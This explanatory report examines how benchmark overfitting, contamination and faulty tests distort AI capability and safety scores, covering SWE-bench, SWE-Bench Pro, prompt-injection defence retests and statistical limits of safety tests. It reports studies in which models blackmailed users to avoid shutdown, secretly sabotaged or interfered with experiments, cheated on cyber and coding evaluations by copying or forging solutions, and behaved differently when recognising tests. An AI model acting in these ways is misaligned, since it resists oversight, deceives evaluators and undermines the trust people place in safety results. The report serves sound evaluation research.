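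Contributors also bring problems from their own jobs. According to Bercovich, most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things that one of the authors once had to do at work. Some later tasks took an author and a reviewer more than 40 hours combined. Bercovich thinks assigning reviewers at random was a mistake, because they could tidy a task but often lacked the expertise to see that its basic idea was wrong. An open project can recruit specialist reviewers from a much larger group.

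Openness helps most with finding errors. Outside users reported some of the faults that led to the 19 repairs in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and outside criticism of Humanity's Last Exam led to HLE-Verified. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues could separate sound tasks from doubtful ones because the project had kept its rejected submissions, review threads and failed runs. Liu found the faults in two leaderboards in a few days, using public files and without running any agents.

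However, publishing the files doesn't ensure that anyone will check them or act on what they find. The organisers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard added warnings to their site but had not corrected the published scores by early November 2026. An outside contributor's fix for the telecom fault in τ²-bench was still waiting for approval.

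## What overfitting does to estimates of safety

When tuning inflates a capability score, users may buy an agent that disappoints them. A distorted safety score can do more damage, because developers and governments use safety scores to decide whether to release a system and how closely to watch it.

### The direction of the error

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether an agent can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. A *behaviour test* measures how often an agent misbehaves, such as by deceiving its user. Overfitting usually biases the two tests' results in opposite directions. An agent fitted to public hacking tasks looks more dangerous, and more useful to security staff, than it is. An agent fitted to a public list of misconduct scenarios looks safer than it is, so its developer may trust it with access it shouldn't have.

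Overstating danger is the more cautious error, but it can lead a developer to withhold a useful system or pay for unnecessary safeguards. An inflated score can also hide a later increase in danger. If an agent already passes nearly every task through shortcuts, its score can hardly rise when it learns to solve the tasks properly.

Incentives can reverse either bias. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and can get one by stopping work on the scaffold early. A researcher looking for misconduct may rewrite a scenario until some model fails it. The failure rate in that scenario then overstates how often the model misbehaves in general.

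### Average rates and worst cases

Most behaviour tests report an *average-case* measure, the share of test scenarios in which the agent misbehaves. A *worst-case* claim is about whether an opponent who can choose the scenario and learn from failed attempts can make the agent misbehave at all.

Suppose an agent always misbehaves in one scenario in 1,000 and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and a test of 300 randomly drawn scenarios would miss the weakness 74% of the time. But an opponent who finds that scenario can exploit it every time. Even an opponent who can't search for weaknesses can keep trying. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attacks will succeed 95% of the time.

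### What zero failures can establish

Serious misconduct is rare in good systems, so a safety test may end with no failures at all. An agent with a true failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent random scenarios without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 scenarios, the limit is 1.0%. It applies to one system that the developer fixed in advance.

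A developer might instead test 20 versions and present the best one. If all 20 had a true failure rate of 1%, each would have a 4.9% chance of no failures in 300 scenarios. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one version had no failures. The union bound accounts for this selection by setting 20 × (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05, which doubles the upper limit on the failure rate for 300 scenarios to 2.0%.

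| Scenarios, no failures | Upper limit, one system fixed in advance | Upper limit, best of 20 fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.020% |

A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. The limits are also too low when the scenarios are related. If the 300 scenarios were 30 ideas with ten variants each, and all variants of an idea gave the same result, the limit for one system would be 9.5%.

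Neither column applies if the developer trained or tuned the system on the scenarios. Suppose an agent fails 15 of 300 scenarios, and for each failure the developer adds an instruction that works only in that scenario. The agent now passes all 300, and the formula would give a limit of 1%, but the agent would still fail about 5% of new scenarios.

### Defences retested against attackers who adapt

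Research on *prompt injection* shows how far average and worst cases can differ. An attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of its user's. AgentDojo, a public benchmark, tests defences with ready-made attacks on simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defended against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

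Later studies found smaller increases. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built software that adapts an attack in only six rounds, based only on how often each version succeeded. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence, then averaged the results.

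| Study | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting | About 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt Sandwiching | About 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
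| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter, with GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | ProtectAI, with GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| He and colleagues | Average across defences, with Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

For the last row, He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. That selection may explain part of the increase. With a second model, the increase was 11.5 points.

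The result of a retest also depends on the attacker. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' tests, but their adapted attacks succeeded 4.6% or 28.0% of the time, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with more computing and feedback. They also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Each measured rate is therefore a lower estimate of what the strongest attacker could achieve.

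These increases don't by themselves prove adaptive overfitting, because an attacker who searches for weaknesses should do better than a fixed list even against a defence that nobody tuned to that list. To isolate the overfitting, researchers would need new fixed attacks written the same way as the old ones. Nasr and colleagues do think small public attack sets create a high risk of overfitting, partly because some developers train their defences on known attacks.

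A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' study succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so every defence added to that model looked nearly perfect. The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document.

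Some defences held up better, especially those that restrict what an agent can do rather than trying to recognise an attack. For three of these, Ma and colleagues found attack success rates of at most 11% for every kind of task. However, one of the three, DRIFT, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a defence that used a separate program to check the model's output had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent random draws, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 0.02%. But they came from one automated attacker that learned as it went, so the limit doesn't apply to a better attacker.

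A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the success rate against a defence outside the model fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack became adaptive. A capable attacker could have reused the fixed attack, so the fall reflects either chance or a poor search. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that found nothing to build on against most combinations of model and defence. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

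### Inflated scores for dangerous capabilities

On cyber tests, agents can look more dangerous than they are because they find answers instead of working them out. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, so only 26.1% of all attempts were clean solutions.

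Earlier audits found far less cheating than the new one. Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating, compared with 15.4% in the new audit. An April 2026 study found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, while the new audit found it in 37.1%.

Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition of cheating, and in their main condition the agents had web access and no instruction against looking up solutions. When they added such an instruction, the share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a sterner version reduced it to 8.5%.

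The 26.1% also understates what the models could do, because a model that cheats on a puzzle may have been able to solve it without cheating. The share of clean solutions rose to 36.0% with one instruction and 34.4% with the other. Without an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean solutions and 11 cheated passes. With the milder instruction, it had 20 clean solutions and no cheated passes. The 41.5% pass rate therefore probably overstated the models' ability by closer to 6 points than 15. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and estimate that chance alone could change one model's result by about four puzzles.

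The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets explicit rules for its cyber tests, but every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

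Cheating can leave an evaluator without a usable estimate. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

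Most of these errors, like the BrowseComp leak, come from contamination or exploitable graders rather than adaptive overfitting.

### Published safety tests as training targets

Developers can also train a model directly on a known safety test or on examples that imitate its style. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies where they could achieve their goals only through harmful acts. In some scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown.

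*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by generating tens of thousands of similar scenarios and training models on examples in which the AI behaved well. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received this kind of training.

In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, the first version of the training reduced misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such scenarios didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the original test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

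New scenarios of the same kind might not have exposed the problem, because the model had learned to behave well in scenarios of that kind. The low score was misleading as evidence of how the model behaves in general. Kapoor and colleagues' rule also applies to safety, so a broader claim about safety needs a holdout that differs more from the original scenarios.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduced new scenarios after Anthropic had reported progress on the old ones. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

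These rates may be too high as estimates of general behaviour, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures. They developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version that would make it fail. Ten of the 12 models showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs each, but that still leaves an upper limit of 13.9% on each model's sabotage rate, even in this scenario.

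### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, *r* its rate of misconduct when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it does not. The test then measures

a·r + (1 − a)·u.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. In real use the rate is 10%, assuming the model never mistakes its work for a test. New scenarios don't remove this bias if they contain the same clues, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Adding more such scenarios makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 2.8%.

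Selection can make the bias worse. Suppose a developer compares this model with another version that has the same two rates but recognises only half the tests. Both misbehave equally often in real use, but the other version scores 5.5%, so the developer keeps the one that scores 2.8% and unintentionally selects for recognising tests.

Recognition can also bias a result upward. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected a fictional AI to act. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show whether its suspicion made a difference.

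Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably measure how often it recognizes a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report it publishes with a new model), quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that the model mentioned being tested less than its predecessor did, but can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic noted an increase in such remarks for a later model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down.

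This makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found the faults it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

### Are public safety tests still worth having?

One reply is that developers should train against public safety tests, because the purpose of finding a fault is to fix it. The blackmail test supports this view, since it helped Anthropic discover that the safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to existing safety exercises, misconduct on the test fell substantially.

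The test also led to training that worked more widely. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This training matched the best result from the look-alike scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Most of those newer models never trained on the look-alikes, so their scores are better evidence of a general improvement than those of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

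The blackmail test could not show which training method had worked more widely, because both brought the measured rate close to zero. The difference appeared only in the separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training on a test sensible when the fault is narrow, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. They consider it risky when the test is a sample of a much broader problem, because it removes the warning sign and may leave the problem in place.

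Public attack suites are similarly useful, but only as a minimum requirement for defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which catch known attacks are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, so a defence that fails a public suite is clearly inadequate.

A separate audit can become a training target too. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their training data was one of the most important parts of their work. If developers choose among such variants by their audit results, they will begin to overfit the audit, especially if they see separate scores for many kinds of misconduct.

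## Measuring how far a leaderboard has drifted from the truth

Evaluators can calculate the fresh-sample gap for agents, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet classifiers. Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks, so their gaps are much harder to measure.

### Estimating the fresh-sample gap

The new tasks should go through the same guidelines, reviews and difficulty filters as the old ones. The safest method is to collect one pool of tasks and split it at random before publishing any of them. The organiser then runs each agent on both sets, keeping its model, scaffold and time limit fixed. The score on the old tasks should come from a new run, because a published score may be the best of several runs.

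The measured gap has four possible parts:

gap = extra difficulty of the new tasks + contamination + adaptive overfitting + chance.

A drop in scores on new tasks doesn't by itself prove overfitting. New tasks are often harder, for example because contributors keep only those that today's models fail.

The part due to chance depends on the number of tasks. With *n*₁ old tasks, *n*₂ new ones and scores of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap is

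√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

For an agent that scores about 50% on 500 public and 100 hidden tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 5.5 points. Most of that error comes from the hidden set because it is smaller. Doubling the public set would reduce the standard error only to 5.2 points, while doubling the hidden set would reduce it to 4.2.

The last column of the table gives the smallest real gap that the usual 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

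| Old tasks | New tasks | Standard error | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 8.5 points | 23.7 points |
| 500 | 100 | 5.5 points | 15.3 points |
| 500 | 500 | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,570 | 1,570 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |

Detecting a gap of 2 points, which would be enough to reorder many leaderboards, would take about 9,800 tasks in each set.

Some published gaps between public and hidden scores are close to zero. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a program generates new cases for each of 41 kinds of engineering problem. Codex solved 38 public cases perfectly and 40 of the hidden ones. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap.

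*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use external tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. All but one of the models scored higher on the public tasks, and the gaps (public score minus private score) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. But every model ran on the same tasks, so if the public ones happened to be easier, nearly every gap would be positive even without overfitting.

### Comparing tuned and untuned agents

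A better test is whether agents tuned on the old tasks lose more on the new ones than agents whose developers never saw the old tasks. If T is the average score of the tuned agents and U that of the untuned ones, the extra loss is

(T_old − T_new) − (U_old − U_new).

Suppose the tuned agents fall from 70% to 58% and the untuned ones from 60% to 53%. Harder tasks could explain the 7 points that both groups lost, leaving the tuned agents' other 5 points to be explained by overfitting or contamination.

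Comparing the score drops of tuned and untuned agents assumes that, without tuning, harder tasks would lower both groups' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are far apart. In Recht and colleagues' model of difficulty, a change that lowers a score of 50% to 34% lowers a score of 90% only to 81%. A strong tuned agent could therefore overfit by several points and still lose no more than a weak untuned one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing agents of similar ability or by applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal CDF, to the scores before measuring the drop.

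Agents that weren't tuned to a popular public benchmark are also hard to find. Agents that predate the benchmark are usually weaker, and the developers of newer agents may have seen the tasks without saying so.

The comparison makes better use of the tasks, because task difficulty affects both groups and largely cancels out. If two agents get different results on a share *d* of the tasks in each set, the standard error of the extra loss is about √(*d*/*n*₁ + *d*/*n*₂). With *d* at 20%, detecting an extra loss of 5 points takes about 1,260 tasks per set. With ten tuned and ten untuned agents, it takes only about 130 tasks per set if the agents' results are independent after accounting for task difficulty. Agents that share a model don't meet this condition, so the real number would be higher.

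The gaps in *MCP-Atlas* show why the choice of groups matters. They averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. Easier public tasks can't fully explain these differences, but the groups were small and nobody outside the companies knows which models were tuned more. The paper treats the pattern as a reason for an audit rather than evidence of contamination.

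Automatic search offers a cleaner comparison because the starting program is the untuned version. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes four search systems that improved programs for contest problems using public test cases. The researchers then scored the starting and final programs on the contests' private cases. For two of the four systems, the public score rose and the private score fell on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. This is adaptive overfitting to a single problem's test cases, so it doesn't show how much a scaffold overfits a whole benchmark.

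### Dated tasks, altered tasks and logs

Other tests look for particular causes of a gap.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks dated after training | Contamination during training | Changes in difficulty over time |
| Reworded or altered tasks | Reliance on familiar names, wording or layout | Solutions that still work after the change |
| Inspection of logs | Copying, tampering and openly recalled answers | Unwritten memory, and changes kept through luck |

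A model can't have trained on tasks created after its training ended, so *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) continuously collects new programming tasks and flags results on tasks older than the model. But if developers have tuned a scaffold on older tasks, a drop in score on newer ones may reflect that tuning as well as contamination. An evaluator can isolate contamination by comparing scores on older and newer tasks from a benchmark that nobody has tuned on yet.

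For the first release of SWE-bench-Live, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports results on 1,319 tasks from January 2024 to April 2025. The best agent's success rate varied only modestly between quarters, with no clear trend.

Altered tasks show whether an agent depends on details that should not matter. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified by rewording the problems, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting some code without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the grader stayed the same.

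Disguising the tasks with new names and reworded problems lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked solutions. Most of the loss came from the new names, and the rewording made little or no difference.

These scores might have fallen because disguised code is harder to work with. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, but the control is too small to rule this explanation out. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes, and a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks. If the disguise changed the result on 10% of the tasks in either direction, the margin of error would be six or seven tasks.

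The number of actions is stronger evidence that familiarity helped. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini needed 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks. However, familiarity is not always a fault, because a model that knows a popular code library well will also be more useful to people who work with that library.

Logs can show how an agent reached an answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter missing from its description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

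### Why more tasks may not make a ranking reliable

A ranking can also mislead because it depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to find out which rankings would hold if the tasks or scaffolds changed. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the differences in score would persist.

Fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models were less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore help readers choose a complete agent even if it is a poor guide to which model is best.

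For *n* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_M / ( V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns) ).

V_M is the lasting variation between models. V_MT is variation because some models suit some tasks better, and V_MS is variation because some models suit some scaffolds better. V_E is all other variation, including chance.

Adding tasks reduces the terms that contain *n* but not V_MS/*s*. If V_MS equals V_M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. A third scaffold would raise that limit to 0.75. The nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds each, and Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

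Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks helped more for ranking models across many kinds of work. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability rose from 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine.

High reliability doesn't rule out overfitting. If a developer has tuned an agent to the public tasks, this analysis will count the extra successes as lasting skill, because it treats those tasks as a fair sample. Checking that assumption still requires new tasks.

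### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is the best documented case of a leaderboard that lost its developers' trust. The original version, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the project's code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. To pass, the patch must satisfy hidden tests based on the project's own fix.

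Some of those tests rejected correct patches, and some reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had 93 professional developers review tasks, as *UTBoost* (2025) recounts. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, and in August 2024 OpenAI released 500 approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when launching new models.

Researchers then found faults that made scores too high. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a 2024 audit by Aleithan and colleagues found that 32.67% of successful patches involved solutions already given in the issue report or its comments. In 2025, Liang and colleagues found that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but only up to 53% for code outside the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues cite another audit, which found that wrong patches could pass 5.2% of the tasks in Verified,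 and they say that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. Users also discovered that the containers for SWE-bench tasks included later versions of the code, so an agent could look up the fix.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

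In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One mathematics task described a single fault, but its tests covered three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%, barely above the record. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient.

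OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns to try to make them reveal what they remembered. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These findings show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised a typical score.

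Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. It also made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.

### What fresh tasks showed

Two 2025 successors to SWE-bench Verified used newer tasks and found much lower scores. SWE-bench-Live tested the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both Verified and Live, using the same setup. The agent solved 43.2% of Verified and 19.25% of Live. The standard error of that gap is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain it.

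Difficulty could explain much of the gap between Verified and Live. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. In Live, the median fix changes 24 lines and the mean is 103. The agent solved 48% of the Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines. Live's tasks also came from an automatic process, without the human screening that Verified received.

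*SWE-bench Goes Live!* also compares results within the new benchmark. The agent solved 22.96% of 216 tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The paper suggests that agents may have overfitted to the SWE-bench projects. The difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

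Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, running each model five times. The last column of the table shows the shift in Φ⁻¹(score), as in the ImageNet comparison.

| Model | Verified | New tasks | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 0.30 |
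| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 0.20 |

The DeepSeek models shifted most, as we would expect if they had benefited more from contamination or tuning. But the reported percentages imply only 105 new tasks, so the standard error of a 21% score could be as high as 4 points. A sample this small can easily mislead. DeepSeek's March version was 4.5 points ahead of its December version on Verified but 0.6 points behind on the new tasks, which looks like overfitting. On a separate set from January, however, it was 2.6 points ahead.

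SWE-rebench has kept adding tasks every month, and *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 by June 2026. Some rankings have carried over from Verified to newer tasks. For example, SWE-rebench notes that Gemini 3 Flash outscored the larger Gemini 3 Pro, 57.6% to 56.5%, as it had in Google's own results on Verified.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had divided its tasks into 731 public ones, 276 from companies' private code, and 858 held-out ones. They chose public projects whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on them.

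Scores on the private company code were much lower. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the company tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Claude led by 0.9 points on the public tasks but trailed by 6.6 on the company tasks. This reversal could reflect contamination or tuning, but the company code may also have suited GPT-5 better.

The held-out tasks offer a better comparison because they resemble the public ones and come from other open-source projects. Deng and colleagues kept them for a later test of overfitting and reported no scores on them. With 731 public and 858 held-out tasks, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points between scores on the two sets.

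The best public score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks. Human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, on July 8, 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An independent audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

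If 30% of the tasks were broken, an agent that solved all the others would score 70%, so the agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Contamination or weak tests could explain this. The human reviewers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which is almost enough to explain the extra 10.3 points.

Agents could also copy solutions. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The lost tasks were worth 15.6 points.

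In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version with 642 tasks, after fixing 391 and removing 89. They also blocked internet access and tested each patch in a fresh container, because some agents had forged missing software packages outside their patch. Engineers checked each corrected instruction by having a colleague solve the task without seeing the original instruction or the reference solution.

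Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Repairs made many tasks solvable. No agent configuration had solved the old versions of 18 of the 27 tasks with corrected instructions. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Part of the audit looked for faults by examining where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, which may have favoured those models. All the public fixes are older than the models tested, so Dan and colleagues can't rule out memorisation.

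The scores are now so high that the benchmark can't rank the best systems. Dan and colleagues also provide 51 harder tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes another approach, in which experts write new tasks about unfamiliar code instead of adapting old GitHub problems.

Developers have continued to report scores despite signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened several versions of SWE-bench for memorised problems and excluded the suspicious ones from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 also carried a note about memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. He adds that OpenAI published its audit findings without identifying the tasks it judged faulty, so outsiders can't recalculate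 the scores with those tasks removed.

### Which error caused what?

The evidence is clearest for faulty tests, because engineers can read a test and show that it rejects a correct patch. On Verified, faulty tests may have lowered an honest agent's score by up to 16 points. Contamination is also well established, and copying on SWE-Bench Pro had a large measured effect. The effect of memorised fixes is less certain, because the disguised-code experiment can't separate memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of a project.

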